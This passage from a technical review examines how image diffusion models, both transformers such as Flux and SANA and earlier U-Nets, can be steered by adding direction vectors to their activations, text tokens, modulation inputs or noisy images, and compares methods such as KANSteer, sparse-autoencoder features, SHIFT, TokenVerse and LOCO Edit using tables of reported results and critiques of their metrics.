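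The curve is better than the line on every measure in every setting. It also predicts stages it wasn't trained on. Trained on only the first three stages, it scored 0.110 for matching the changes across all five, compared with 0.050 for the line. But the curve still leaves nearly half of the change in activations unexplained.

It is less clear how far the attributes really depart from a straight line. Butt and colleagues measured how much of the change to each middle stage lies off the line between the first and last stages, on a scale from 0 (on the line) to 1 (perpendicular to it). The values were always above 0.4 and usually above 0.7. But each prompt also adds content unrelated to the attribute. If "wavy" moves the activations halfway along the line to "coily" and adds an equally large change that has nothing to do with curliness, the measure would be about 0.7 (assuming it is a ratio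 of lengths), even though curliness itself lies on a straight line. Averaging over many seeds doesn't remove this extra content, because it comes from the wording.

The shape of the learned curve also suggests moderate bending. Over the full range of a concept, the best straight-line fit leaves 25 percent of the curve's variance unexplained for hair curliness and 14 percent for facial expression, two of the most strongly curved concepts. Over shorter ranges it leaves less. Some of the unexplained variance may not come from bending, because uneven speed along a perfectly straight path would also register as nonlinearity. Comparing KANSteer with a straight path whose speed is learned would show how much of its advantage depends on the curve.

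The choice of concepts also favours curves. A caterpillar becoming a butterfly, or spring turning to deep winter, involves different changes at different stages, and nobody would expect one direction to cover them all. In the butterfly example, the line had barely changed the picture even at the final stage, where its directional score was only 0.012, so the problem wasn't a sudden jump. For phases of the moon, the line did almost as well as the curve, scoring 0.195 against 0.227 at the full moon.

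These results are compatible with the smooth smiles that Kwon and colleagues produced in h-space, because going from a neutral face to a smile is a smaller change than going from sobbing to laughing, as in Butt and colleagues' work. Nobody has measured such a long sequence at the U-Net bottleneck, so the bending may not be specific to transformers.

The evaluation used 600 unseen seeds for each stage but only one prompt template per concept, such as a young man in a black shirt facing the camera against a plain background. It therefore tests whether an edit transfers between similar pictures, but not whether it transfers between different scenes. Butt and colleagues also report no comparison with random vectors.

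### Finding directions with sparse autoencoders

The methods above start with a known goal, such as a reward or a list of attributes. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns a dictionary of directions, and researchers then work out what each direction does. In *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the residual stream of FLUX.1-schnell, mainly after block 18.

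At first, more than 99 percent of the dictionary's features almost never activated. Most of the variance in Flux's stream lies in a few dozen directions, so the SAE used its capacity on them. Rescaling the activations to have equal variance in every direction reduced that share to under 30 percent.

Butt and colleagues found a related problem in what block 18 adds to the stream. The largest change to any token was 120 to 160 times the typical one, yet removing the changes to the largest 1 percent of tokens did not visibly change the picture. They estimate that a few dozen such tokens would account for about 99 percent of the squared error in an unfiltered fit. A plain average or a PCA of Flux's activations may therefore describe mostly numbers that don't affect the attribute, so methods from h-space might fail even in a transformer that has usable directions.

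Shabalin and colleagues steered the model by adding one feature's direction to the tokens in a rectangle of the picture. This often produced what the feature seemed to represent, but only if the prompt was already related to it. A feature for anime style changed pictures made from "A cartoon" but had no effect on those made from "A person", so its effect was clearly not homogeneous. They steered only during the first five of seven steps, because steering throughout caused visible artifacts. Subtracting a feature sometimes worked but removed only small details. They showed example pictures but reported no success rate and no comparison with random directions.

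Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *D-Scope*, tested single SAE directions much more systematically. They trained 150 SAEs on SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt, two transformers that generate a picture in one step, and steered after layer 14. Their method finds a direction from a text query such as "red dress". It uses SigLIP 2, a network similar to CLIP, to convert the 64 picture patches that activate each feature most strongly into vectors, then picks the feature whose average vector is closest to the query's. A second version, contrastive retrieval, first subtracts the vector for "dress" from the one for "red dress", so that it searches for redness instead of dresses.

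The edit adds the chosen direction to the tokens of one object:

h′_{t,p} = h_{t,p} + M_p · ρ · R(t) · u

Here u is the feature's direction scaled to length 1. M_p is 1 for tokens inside the object's mask, which a separate segmentation network makes, and 0 elsewhere. R(t) is the typical length of an activation at step t, so a strength of ρ = 0.2 adds a vector a fifth as long as a typical activation.

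The benchmark has 1,000 cases: 100 changes, such as turning a wooden chair into a metal one, in ten contexts each. The next table gives the increase in similarity between the edited region and the query, multiplied by 1,000. A "case-specific vector" is the difference between average activations for the original prompt and for a prompt describing the finished edit. Computing it requires generating the target picture first, unlike the SAE direction.

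| Model | New prompt | Case-specific vector | SAE direction, best dictionary | SAE direction, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SANA-Sprint | 37.9 | 38.8 | 33.4 | 30.6 |
| Nitro-1-PixArt | 36.4 | 29.0 | 22.6 | 19.9 |
| SANA | 39.3 | 34.8 | 30.0 | 28.4 |

The best dictionaries reached 78 to 86 percent of the gain from the case-specific vector. Changes of colour and texture worked best, and changes of shape or state, such as opening an umbrella, worked worst. In SANA-Sprint, the SAE edit changed the picture outside the object much less than a new prompt did (LPIPS distance of 0.166 versus 0.393).

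The row for SANA also gives some evidence on whether a direction keeps working across timesteps. SANA, the slower model from which SANA-Sprint derives, takes many steps. Xu and colleagues reused the directions from SANA-Sprint, adding the same one at every step. Most of the gain remained, but the rest of the image changed more than it had in the one-step model.

The scores are somewhat inflated because Xu and colleagues tried ten strengths for every case and reported the highest SigLIP 2 score. Even a random direction could show an average gain under this rule, and the benchmark has no random-direction baseline. The case-specific vector benefits from the same selection, which brings the two methods' scores closer together. Xu and colleagues report average gains, not how often the edit succeeded.

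They did use a good control in a smaller experiment on removing artistic styles. Wherever the feature for a style was strongly active, they reversed its sign. With the best settings, a classifier no longer recognised the style in 53.8 percent of SANA-Sprint's pictures and 44.0 percent of Nitro's. When they applied the edit for a different style instead, those figures were only 3.5 and 1.2 percent. This control shows that the features are specific, and it is a fairer comparison than a random vector because both edits use directions that the network uses. However, the edit isn't a fixed vector, since its size depends on how active the feature is.

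*TIDE* (Huang, Zhuo and colleagues, 2025) trained SAEs on all 28 layers of a PixArt transformer. The SAEs used the timestep to rescale and shift the activations before encoding them. This raised the cosine similarity of reconstructions on unseen data only from 0.962 to 0.964, so one dictionary seems to describe most of the run even without the timestep.

Huang and colleagues' main causal test replaced a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction. The model then predicted noise about as well as before, which shows that the dictionary preserves the information the later layers use, but not that any single feature controls an attribute. They also use the features for image editing and style transfer.

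A dictionary can describe activations almost perfectly and still be of little use for steering them. One that Xu and colleagues trained on layer 2 of Nitro-1-PixArt reproduced 99.97 percent of the variance but used only 1.5 percent of its features, which leaves almost nothing to steer with.

### Do the successful layers coincide?

The studies agree on the layer more often than the evidence warrants, because most of them chose one in advance.

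| Study | Model | Source of the vectors | Blocks steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meral and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Flux | every block | every block |
| Butt and colleagues | Flux | block 18 | blocks 18 to 56 |
| Shabalin and colleagues | Flux | mainly block 18 | mainly block 18 |
| Xu and colleagues | SANA-Sprint, Nitro-1-PixArt, SANA | layer 14 | layer 14 |

Block 18 is the last of Flux's joint blocks, and Avrahami and colleagues had already found it to be one of the ten most important. Shabalin and colleagues chose it because it is halfway through the model's parameters, although it is only a third of the way through the blocks. Layer 14 is halfway through a 28-layer network such as PixArt. Both choices are therefore in the middle, by parameter count or by layer count, but neither study steered at a range of depths to see whether the middle was best.

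Butt and colleagues justify choosing block 18 with a causal test, in which leaving out what the block adds to the image stream made the pictures lose the requested attribute. Avrahami and colleagues had found that removing the block also changes the layout and the subject's identity, so the effect of removing it isn't specific to attributes. KANSteer adds its vectors at block 18 and all 38 blocks after it, so it's impossible to tell how much block 18 contributes to the edit. Fixed vectors have also worked elsewhere in Flux, in the attention layers that Zaleska and colleagues steered and in the hidden activations that *SHIFT* edits.

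Only Meral and colleagues used steering to compare blocks at different depths. They kept the vectors for just eight of Stable Diffusion 3.5's 24 blocks at a time.

| Vectors kept | Gain in legible text | Gain in preference |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks 0–7 | 0.167 | 0.544 |
| Blocks 8–15 | 0.193 | 0.746 |
| Blocks 16–23 | 0.048 | 0.318 |
| Blocks 0–15 | 0.323 | 1.154 |
| All blocks | 0.325 | 1.416 |

The middle third did best for both goals, but the first third came close for legible text, and no group matched the full set. In Flux, the vectors for the 19 joint blocks alone gave about three quarters of the full set's preference gain. Meral and colleagues had fitted all the vectors together, so a group fitted on its own might do better than these figures suggest, as the image-token vectors did. In these results, the first two thirds of the network did better than the last third. Ahn and colleagues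 found the attention heads that matter for general quality in Stable Diffusion 3 in the same broad region. The results don't identify a single best layer, whereas Asyrp's comparison identified the U-Net bottleneck.

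## Does the editable meaning enter through the text and modulation inputs?

In text-conditioned transformers, many of the easiest directions to find are in the prompt's representation rather than the image tokens. Researchers have edited pictures by changing either the text tokens or the pooled prompt vector that feeds the modulation. Meral and colleagues' vectors also depended more on the text stream when both the text and image streams were available. One could conclude that the counterpart to h-space is in the conditioning.

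A smile produced by changing the prompt's representation may show only that the model follows its prompt. But the face models in which Kwon and colleagues found h-space have no text input, so their smile direction belongs to a representation that the network itself learned.

### Adding a vector to the encoded prompt

Ekin and Gandelsman find their directions without running the image model at all. For each concept, a language model writes 100 pairs of sentences that differ only in that concept, such as "an image of a smiling person" and "an image of a frowning person". The text encoder turns each sentence into one vector per token. Ekin and Gandelsman average the vectors of the words that express the concept, giving E_i⁺ and E_i⁻ for pair i, and compute

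s = (1/K) · Σ (E_i⁺ − E_i⁻), d = s / ‖s‖

where K is the number of pairs. They then add α · d to selected tokens of the user's prompt. A small language model selects the tokens: for a smile, it picks "man" in "a portrait of a man" but "sad" in "a portrait of a sad man". To find a useful range for α, a search procedure generates about 14 trial pictures per prompt.

The choice of tokens affects both how well an edit succeeds and how much it changes the picture. With the selected tokens, edits in FLUX.1-dev had a success score of 0.38 and changed the picture by 0.20 on the DreamSim distance. Steering only the first token lowered these to 0.15 and 0.06, and steering all tokens raised them to 0.44 and 0.34. If the pairs contrast "a young woman" with "an old man", the age vector also changes gender, just as correlated attributes in photographs entangled the labelled directions of Haas and colleagues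 in h-space.

These edits do well on homogeneity because d is the same for every picture. But the direction is a property of the text encoder, and Ekin and Gandelsman point out that it works unchanged in any image or video model with the same encoder. It therefore tells us little about how a particular transformer represents images. Steering along it also can't produce anything that a prompt can't. The image model they used draws hands with five fingers even when the prompt asks for six, so steering between five and six fingers has no effect.

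There doesn't seem to be a unique smile direction in the encoder's output either. SAEdit finds its vectors with a sparse autoencoder, and their cosine similarity to the other method's vectors is 0.03 for a smile and −0.01 for anime style. Ekin and Gandelsman conclude that a concept can have several valid directions. The two smile vectors could still share a small component that produces the smile, since a shared component with 17 percent of each vector's length would be enough for a cosine of 0.03.

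### Text and image as a joint latent

*Latent Space Disentanglement in Diffusion Transformers Enables Precise Zero-shot Semantic Editing* (Shuai, Wu and colleagues, 2024) argues that the editable space is a "joint latent" consisting of the encoded prompt and the noisy image latent, which the transformer processes together. The paper claims that different attributes have separate directions in this space, and that neither the prompt nor the image latent alone is enough for every edit.

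Their first demonstration moves the encoded prompt from a description of the original picture, z_c0, toward a description of the desired one, z_c1:

z̃_c = z_c0 + α · (z_c1 − z_c0)

Increasing α gradually adds a smile. The second demonstration uses two pictures that differ mainly in a coat, adds noise to both, and moves the latent from one to the other in the same way. At α = 1, the first procedure is ordinary prompting, and the second gives the network the noisy picture of the coat. Success at the endpoint is therefore unsurprising, and only the smooth change at intermediate values of α is informative.

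Neither the image latent nor the text is always enough on its own. Noise removes some attributes from the image latent, and if the prompt doesn't mention them, the model fills them in at random, which can change a person's ethnicity or glasses. Changing only the text didn't add a purple coat to a woman by the sea. In Shuai and colleagues' examples, text alone was enough to edit smiles, age and wrinkles, but not size, shape or lighting.

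Their editing method, Encode-Identify-Manipulate, works as follows:

1. Encode. GPT-4 describes the source picture and the desired one. The method encodes both descriptions and adds noise to the source picture up to 75 percent of the timesteps.
2. Identify. The text direction is the difference between the two encoded descriptions. An iterative search finds the image direction.
3. Manipulate. The method adds both directions to the joint latent and denoises it.

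The search repeatedly moves the image latent along

G = 2 · [ε(z′, z̃_c) − ε(z′, z_s)] + 2λ · [ε(z, z̃_c) − ε(z′, z̃_c)]

Here z is the original noisy latent, z′ is the adjusted one, z_s encodes a short phrase for the target, such as "purple coat", and ε is the predicted noise. The first term is meant to reduce the difference between the predictions under the edited description and the short phrase. The second limits how much the adjustment changes the prediction.

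Shuai and colleagues tested the method on 576 images. The next table compares the full method with each of its two halves. The background column gives the LPIPS distance multiplied by 1,000, and the last column gives the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 detected a gradual change of the requested kind.

| Edit | Match to text (CLIP) | Change to background | Gradual change |
|---|---|---|---|
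| Text only | 31.2 | 183.5 | 29.2 |
| Image only | 30.9 | 190.2 | 27.4 |
| Both | 34.3 | 133.6 | 43.8 |

Editing the text and the image latent together clearly works better than editing either alone, which suggests that not everything editable is in the text. But the search uses the text to compute a new image direction for each picture, so the results don't show that the image latent has attribute directions shared across pictures. That latent is also the network's input, like u-space in U-ViT.

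### A disentanglement score that rewards doing nothing

The claim that transformers separate attributes better than U-Nets depends largely on a new metric. Take a photograph x with a known attribute, add noise, and reconstruct it twice, once with a prompt that states the attribute correctly and once with a prompt that states the opposite. If a and b are the distances from x to the first and second reconstructions, the score is

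SDE = a/b + b

where lower is better. The first term falls as the false prompt changes the picture more than the true one does. The second falls as the edited picture stays closer to the original.

On 2,000 celebrity photographs, Flux scored between 1.07 and 1.21 for six attributes, while the U-Net of Stable Diffusion 2.1 scored between 1.12 and 1.42. Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5 were close to Flux.

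A model that ignored the attribute could do just as well. Its two reconstructions would be the same, so b would equal a and the score would be 1 + a. With a reconstruction error of 0.1, that is 1.1, about what Flux scored. If a model made the edit and this doubled the distance to 0.2, it would score 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. The transformers' lower scores may therefore reflect better reconstruction. The metric also doesn't measure whether other attributes changed. Stable Diffusion 2.1 is an older model, and it differs from Flux in much more than architecture.

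Shuai and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise a colour from the attention map of the colour word, then applied them to the map of the object word, such as "car". The classifiers tended to recognise the colour in the U-Net but did little better than chance in the transformer. This suggests that the transformer mixes the two words less, but the experiment didn't test any editing direction.

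### Steering text tokens after each block

In *SHIFT*, Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov steer the text tokens inside the transformer, after each of Flux's 19 joint blocks. They run the model on pairs of prompts with and without a concept, such as "an elephant" and "an elephant in cyberpunk style", using the same noise for both. To get the steering direction, they take the average difference in the text tokens and scale it to length 1 for each token. They subtract this direction to remove a concept and add it to introduce one, then restore each token's original length. They also steer the pooled prompt vector.

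The direction has a separate vector for each of the 512 token positions and each block, about 30 million numbers in total. It comes from the first denoising step alone and needs only 20 prompt pairs for an object, or 135 for nudity. It is the same for every prompt, but its strength isn't:

α = γ · η · c

Here γ is a base strength, and c is the cosine similarity between the prompt and the concept in CLIP's text space, clipped to between 0 and a small maximum. The value of η comes from a linear classifier applied to the current text tokens. When the classifier gives a 50 percent probability that the concept is present, η is about 1, and at 90 percent it is about 9. The method therefore has little effect when the concept is absent.

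| Model | Concept to remove | Measure | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-schnell | Nudity | detections, 4,703 prompts | 612 | 105 |
| FLUX.1-dev | Nudity | detections, 4,703 prompts | 605 | 152 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Nudity | detections, 4,703 prompts | 267 | 29 |
| FLUX.1-schnell | Seven kinds of inappropriate content | share of images | 40.6% | 14.0% |
| FLUX.1-schnell | Snoopy | CLIP match to "Snoopy" | 28.0 | 14.4 |
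| FLUX.1-schnell | Glasses | share of images | 93.2% | 52.2% |
| FLUX.1-schnell | Smile | share of images | 71.8% | 47.4% |

On FLUX.1-schnell, the best competing method left 342 detections of nudity. SHIFT hardly affected the quality of ordinary pictures, raising FID from 31.63 to 31.91. Directions from schnell also worked in FLUX.1-dev, leaving 156 detections.

The method also works on prompts that don't name the concept. Only 72 of the 4,703 prompts refer to nudity explicitly, and on the rest, detections in FLUX.1-dev still fell from 544 to 146. The Snoopy direction also worked on prompts for "Charlie Brown's dog". But the text encoder may already connect that phrase with Snoopy, so this result doesn't show that the transformer does.

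SHIFT is weaker on the small facial attributes that researchers usually edit in h-space. Its edits to smiles, glasses and hats also changed much of the rest of the picture at the strength that removed about a third of the smiles. Konovalova and colleagues also added smiles and changed people's gender and age, but they show these results only as pictures.

They chose to steer the text tokens after each block because an attention output contains only what that layer adds, not the differences already in the stream. In their nudity test, steering the attention outputs for the text tokens left 97 detections with an FID of 34.5, while steering after the block left 85 with an FID of 32.3. The advantage is modest, and because both versions steer text tokens, the test doesn't show whether steering image tokens would have worked better.

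### Editing through modulation

A single change to the pooled prompt vector can affect every block. *FluxSpace* makes its coarse edits this way. Let c be the pooled vector of the original prompt and c_e that of the edit prompt. The method removes the part of c_e that points along c, then blends the remainder with c:

c_e′ = c_e − (c · c_e / ‖c‖²) · c

ĉ = (1 − λ) · c + λ · c_e′

At the default λ of 0.5, the edit also halves the contribution of the original prompt. Dalva and colleagues modulate the text tokens with ĉ and the image tokens with c, so even this edit affects the image only through joint attention.

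Garibi and colleagues (2025), in *TokenVerse*, make modulation edits more local. They first compute a direction from two pooled prompt vectors, one with an attribute and one without:

Δ = MLP(t, e_attribute) − MLP(t, e_neutral)

Adding w · Δ to the modulation of every token can turn a dog into a poodle, but it also changes the cat beside it. Changing the modulation of only the text token "dog" mostly affected the dog. The image tokens then keep their original modulation and change only because they attend to the altered text token.

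This limits an edit to part of the image without a mask, which is hard to do with a vector shared by all image tokens. It works for poses and lighting as well as objects, since the direction only has to be attached to a word. Garibi and colleagues also learn directions from a picture and its caption, by training a small network to predict one for each word. They can then attach the direction for a particular doll to the word "doll" in a new prompt. In a study with 37 participants, their method received the highest ratings for preserving such concepts. *Mod-Adapter* (2025) describes a network that predicts these directions for new concepts without separate training for each.

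Garibi and colleagues also added the same learned directions to the text tokens before the first block, but this reproduced the concepts poorly. Modulation may work better because it acts in every block, whereas later blocks can overwrite a change made only at the start. The comparison consists only of example pictures. Two concepts with the same name, such as two different dolls, also still cause problems.

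### An input can steer the model without storing its meaning

Although editing through modulation can succeed, the pooled vector seems to contribute little to the attributes in normal generation. *Rethinking Global Text Conditioning in Diffusion Transformers* (Starodubcev, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2026) tested this by setting the vector's prompt component to zero. In FLUX.1-schnell, the CLIP score fell from 30.1 to 29.0 for short prompts and from 33.1 to 32.8 for long ones. In HiDream-Fast, another transformer, the score didn't change. Several newer models, including Qwen-Image, have no pooled prompt vector.

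Yet the same input can change pictures considerably when the experimenter exaggerates it. Starodubcev and colleagues replace the modulation vector y(p) for prompt p with

ŷ = y(p) + w · (y(p₊) − y(p₋))

where p₊ and p₋ are contrasting prompts, such as "long hair" and "short hair". In their examples, this lengthens hair and modernises cars. With prompts about visual quality, people preferred the look of the steered FLUX.1-schnell pictures in 72 percent of comparisons.

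They added such an input to COSMOS, which had none, by training a small network and keeping the rest of the model frozen. The new input made almost no difference in normal use, but when it was used for steering, people preferred the complexity of the steered pictures in 70 percent of comparisons. A successful edit at an input therefore doesn't show that the model had been using that input to represent the attribute, since the edit may work only because the later layers respond to it.

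### Do the text tokens become part of the image representation?

The objection that prompt edits show only that the model follows its prompt applies most clearly to Ekin and Gandelsman's vectors, which come entirely from the text encoder. It applies less clearly to SHIFT, because Flux's joint blocks update the text tokens using the image. After a few blocks, a text token may contain information about the particular image as well as the prompt. *FluxSpace* notes that the interaction changes both representations. If so, the model uses the text tokens inside the network to hold information while it builds the image, and a direction in those tokens could be a real counterpart to one in h-space.

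The architecture allows this, but SHIFT's results suggest that its directions mostly act before much information from the image can have reached the text tokens. Konovalova and colleagues varied the blocks and steps at which they steered FLUX.1-schnell, which generates a picture in four steps. Lower scores in the table mean that steering removed Snoopy more completely.

| Text tokens steered after | Steps | CLIP match to "Snoopy" |
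|---|---|---|
| No block, pooled vector only | all four | 26.5 |
| Blocks 0–6 | all four | 21.7 |
| Blocks 6–12 | all four | 24.9 |
| Blocks 12–18 | all four | 26.2 |
| All 19 joint blocks | first two | 18.8 |
| All 19 joint blocks | last two | 26.5 |
| All 19 joint blocks | all four | 18.7 |

Steering in the last two steps was no better than steering the pooled vector alone. Steering the early blocks also worked much better than steering the late ones, partly because an early edit reaches all the blocks after it. The vectors come from the first step, when the image input is pure noise, and from pairs with identical noise, so the difference they capture comes from the wording of the prompts.

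The table also limits SHIFT's evidence for stability across timesteps. Reusing the first step's vectors at every step scored 18.7, the same as computing new ones for each step. But steering in the last two steps had almost no effect, so the score would have been about the same even if the reused vectors were useless there.

*DifFRACT* traces which internal features the output depends on. In FLUX.1-schnell, features in the text stream account for 89.9 percent of this dependence at the first step and 5.4 percent at the fourth. The same shift occurs in FLUX.1-dev and in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, where it is only half complete when the noise level has fallen to about a quarter. The prompt evidently supplies much of the content early, and the image tokens carry it afterward. This is consistent with Meral and colleagues' success with vectors fitted for the image tokens alone.

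Attributes that the prompt doesn't specify allow a fairer comparison with h-space. For example, Zaleska and colleagues derived their gender vectors from differences between images generated from neutral prompts, rather than from differences between prompts.

The same approach could test the reply about joint blocks. An experimenter would generate many pictures from one prompt that doesn't mention a smile, sort them by whether the person smiles, and subtract one group's average text tokens from the other's after each block. The prompt is identical in both groups, so any consistent difference must have reached the text tokens from the image. If adding that difference to the text tokens produced smiles in new pictures, and adding a random vector of the same length didn't, the text tokens would be part of the model's image representation and not just a copy of the prompt.

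## Do editing directions need a special layer at all?

Researchers have edited images, with varying success, at the noisy input, the U-Net bottleneck, the attention outputs, the residual stream and the text tokens. One possible explanation is that editing directions are a property of the function the denoiser computes, regardless of the network's architecture. To remove noise well, a denoiser has to keep changes to the noisy image that could be part of a real picture, such as slightly raised corners of the mouth, and remove those that are only noise. The changes that remain in the predicted clean image are candidate editing directions, and the bottleneck may only be a convenient place to find them.

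### Measuring the noisy image with the bottleneck

Park, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, edited the noisy image x_t itself but used the bottleneck to decide how. Ordinary distance between noisy images is a poor guide to meaning, because so much of x_t is noise. They therefore measure a small change v to x_t by how far it moves the bottleneck activations h_t:

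‖v‖²_h = vᵀJᵀJv, where J = ∂h_t/∂x_t

This is called a pullback metric because it carries ordinary length at the bottleneck back to the space of noisy images. If two changes are equally large in pixels but the first moves h_t ten times as far as the second, the first is ten times as long under this metric.

The longest directions by this measure are the leading right singular vectors of J. Park and colleagues find them by power iteration, as Haas and colleagues did for the derivative of the output with respect to the bottleneck. They then change x_t at a single timestep and let the unmodified model finish the picture. Adding v directly sometimes gives noisy results, so they add the network's response to v instead:

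x_t ← x_t + γ · [ε(x_t + v) − ε(x_t)]

In their examples, edits at t = T made coarse changes, such as age or species, and edits at 0.6T made finer ones, such as facial expression. Random directions spoiled the picture. But when they kept only the part of a random direction that lay along the leading 50 directions, it changed attributes such as pose without distortion.

The method never edits the bottleneck, but it uses the bottleneck to measure the size of changes to x_t and to transfer a direction from one picture to another. To reuse a direction v on a second face, Park and colleagues convert it to a bottleneck direction u = Jv, keep the part of u that lies along the second face's leading bottleneck directions, and convert that part back into a change to the second face's noisy image. The bottleneck direction stays nearly the same from face to face, but the change to x_t can differ.

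This transfer worked well at t = T but poorly at 0.6T. The leading bottleneck directions of different images are most alike at T and diverge as the noise falls. An earlier preprint, *Unsupervised Discovery of Semantic Latent Directions in Diffusion Models* (Park, Kwon and colleagues, 2023), had matched and averaged such directions to get shared ones. In Stable Diffusion, each prompt had its own shared directions.

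These results show that one can edit without changing any internal layer, but the transfer between pictures still relies on the bottleneck. Park and colleagues leave open whether transformers have a layer that could provide a similar measure.

### Leaving out the bottleneck

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Low-Dimensional Subspaces in Diffusion Models for Controllable Image Editing*, don't use an internal layer at all. Their method, LOCO Edit, works with the map from the noisy image to the predicted clean image, P_t. If J is now the derivative of P_t with respect to x_t, then for a small step λ along v

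P_t(x_t + λv) ≈ P_t(x_t) + λJv

Let v_i be a right singular vector of J, with singular value σ_i and matching left singular vector u_i. Moving x_t by λ along v_i changes the predicted clean image by λσ_i·u_i, so we can tell in advance what the edit will do.

To edit only the eyes, for example, the method works as follows:

1. Run DDIM backwards to get the noisy image, usually at a timestep between 0.5T and 0.7T.
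2. Take the derivative of the eye region alone and choose one of its five leading directions, v.
3. Find the five leading directions for the rest of the picture and remove their part from v.
4. Add the result to x_t once, then denoise as usual.

The third step works well only if a few directions account for most of what can change outside the eyes. Chen and colleagues therefore measured the numerical rank of J, the smallest number of singular values whose squares make up 98 percent of the sum of all the squares. The rank was less than a tenth of the number of values in the image between 0.2T and 0.7T, but approached the full number near pure noise and near the clean image. For a 64×64 colour image, though, a tenth is still about 1,200 directions.

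Since P_t is x_t minus the scaled predicted noise, a change to x_t that doesn't affect P_t must be absorbed almost entirely by the predicted noise. So if P_t responds to few directions, the predicted noise must respond to nearly all of them. This holds for any good denoiser, with or without skip connections.

Saito and Matsubara (2025), in *Be Tangential to Manifold*, also measure distance between noisy images without using an internal layer. They use the score s, a rescaled and sign-reversed form of the predicted noise that points toward more probable images. The predicted clean image is

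P_t = [x_t + (1 − α_t) · s] / √α_t

If the score s stays the same when x_t changes, the change passes straight into P_t. If s changes strongly in the opposite direction, it cancels the change. Saito and Matsubara therefore look for directions in which the score changes least, which are roughly those in which P_t changes most. They use these directions to blend pictures and to keep prompt guidance from distorting images, not to edit attributes.

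### Which networks did LOCO Edit cover?

Chen and colleagues measured rank and linearity in a transformer, U-ViT, trained on faces and on ImageNet, but they did all their editing in U-Nets. Their measurements of U-ViT include the autoencoder's decoder, so they don't describe the transformer alone. They also measured a U-Net for small CIFAR-10 pictures, the text-to-image model DeepFloyd IF, and a model trained by flow matching, the family of methods that includes Flux's rectified flow.

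The paper edits images from models that generate faces, animals, flowers and churches, and from DeepFloyd IF, Stable Diffusion and a Latent Consistency Model, which generates a picture in a few steps. The Latent Consistency Model ran for four steps with the edit made at the second, so the method isn't limited to long runs. The paper lists editing in transformers and flow-matching models as future work.

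Chen and colleagues test linearity by comparing the actual prediction after a step with the linear estimate, using cosine similarity and the ratio of lengths. Both vectors contain the original prediction P_t(x_t), which can hide errors in the change and makes the test less demanding than it looks. Suppose P_t(x_t) has length 100, the true change and the change predicted by the linear formula each have length 10, and all three are at right angles to one another. The cosine is then 0.99 and the ratio of lengths is 1, even though the formula gets the direction of the change completely wrong. A better test would compare only the changes.

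### The theorem behind it

Chen and colleagues derive low rank and linearity from a simplified model of images. They assume that clean images lie on K flat subspaces, which are at right angles to each other and equally likely. Each has far fewer dimensions than the image, and the coordinates within it follow a standard Gaussian distribution. The best possible prediction is then

E[x_0 | x_t] = √α_t · Σ_k w_k · M_k M_kᵀ x_t

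where M_k M_kᵀ projects x_t onto subspace k, and the weights w_k add up to 1 and depend on x_t. With only one subspace, the prediction is exactly linear. With several, it curves only because the weights change.

The rank of J is therefore at most the total dimension of the subspaces. The error of the linear formula grows roughly with the square of the step size and is proportional to α_t/(1 − α_t), so it is small when the noise is high. As t approaches T, the leading singular vectors span the same subspaces that contain the images.

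The theorem does not depend on the architecture, so it is the best support for the view that editing directions are a property of the function the denoiser computes. But it assumes an ideal denoiser and very simple data. It also puts an upper limit on the rank at every noise level, whereas the measured rank is high at very low and very high noise, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

The theorem doesn't explain why individual directions have recognisable meanings, either. Near t = T all the weights approach 1/K, so J becomes a multiple of a projection and all its nonzero singular values are equal. Any set of perpendicular directions within the subspace is then an equally valid set of singular vectors. The model therefore predicts that all images share a space of possible changes, but not that any of the singular vectors corresponds to a recognisable change such as a smile.

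### How well do the directions transfer?

Chen and colleagues asked human raters to judge whether editing directions transferred between celebrity photographs. For each method, they took 15 directions, each from one picture, and applied each direction to three other pictures at positive and negative strength, which gave 90 cases. A transfer counted as successful if the same features changed in the original picture and the new one.

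| Method | Where it edits | Local edits that succeeded | Transfers that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOCO Edit | noisy image | 80% | 91% |
| Asyrp | bottleneck | 47% | 58% |
| Derivative of the predicted noise | noisy image | 37% | 24% |
| Park and colleagues | noisy image, using the bottleneck | 32% | 14% |

This is good evidence of homogeneity, because LOCO Edit adds the same array to every image. It is also evidence against the claim that a direction from one noisy image must be converted before it can be used on another. Park and colleagues had already found that their own transfers worked poorly at 0.6T, which may explain their method's low score if the comparison used a similar timestep.

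The scoring of local edits favours LOCO Edit. An edit passed only if it changed exactly one feature from a list that included eyes, nose, hair and mouth, so a successful change of age could still be scored as a failure.

The photographs are also an easy case because the faces in this collection are aligned. Chen and colleagues show that the array for editing eyes looks like a pair of eyes, and the one for lips looks like lips. Such arrays depend on this alignment, though the directions still worked when faces were moderately shifted or differed in gender and shape. They did almost nothing to pictures without the relevant feature.

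Chen and colleagues also compared the bottleneck, h_t, with the noisy image, x_t, inside one CIFAR-10 U-Net. The output responded much less to changes in h_t than to changes in x_t, and they concluded that the bottleneck was unsuitable for their method. But the size of a derivative depends on the scale of the activations. Multiplying all the bottleneck activations by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 would leave the network's output unchanged but shrink the derivative with respect to h_t to a tenth. Their method also edits only once, whereas Asyrp adds its array at many steps, so small effects can build up.

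### Changing the predicted velocity

Endo, Hao and Sumi (2026), in *FlowSlider*, edit Flux and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, both transformers, using only the networks' final outputs. They start from an existing method, FlowEdit, which transforms a source picture using the difference between two predicted velocities. Let V(z, c) be the velocity for noisy image z and prompt c. At each step there are two noisy images with the same noise: z_src, made from the source picture, and z_tar, made from the picture as edited so far. FlowSlider splits FlowEdit's velocity difference in two:

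steering = V(z_tar, c_tar) − V(z_tar, c_src)

fidelity = V(z_tar, c_src) − V(z_src, c_src)

Here c_src describes the source picture and c_tar the desired one. The steering term compares two prompts on the same noisy image, and the fidelity term compares two noisy images under the same prompt. The edited picture then follows the velocity

fidelity + s · steering

Setting s = 1 gives ordinary FlowEdit. Larger values strengthen the edit without enlarging the fidelity term, the part that keeps the picture close to the source.

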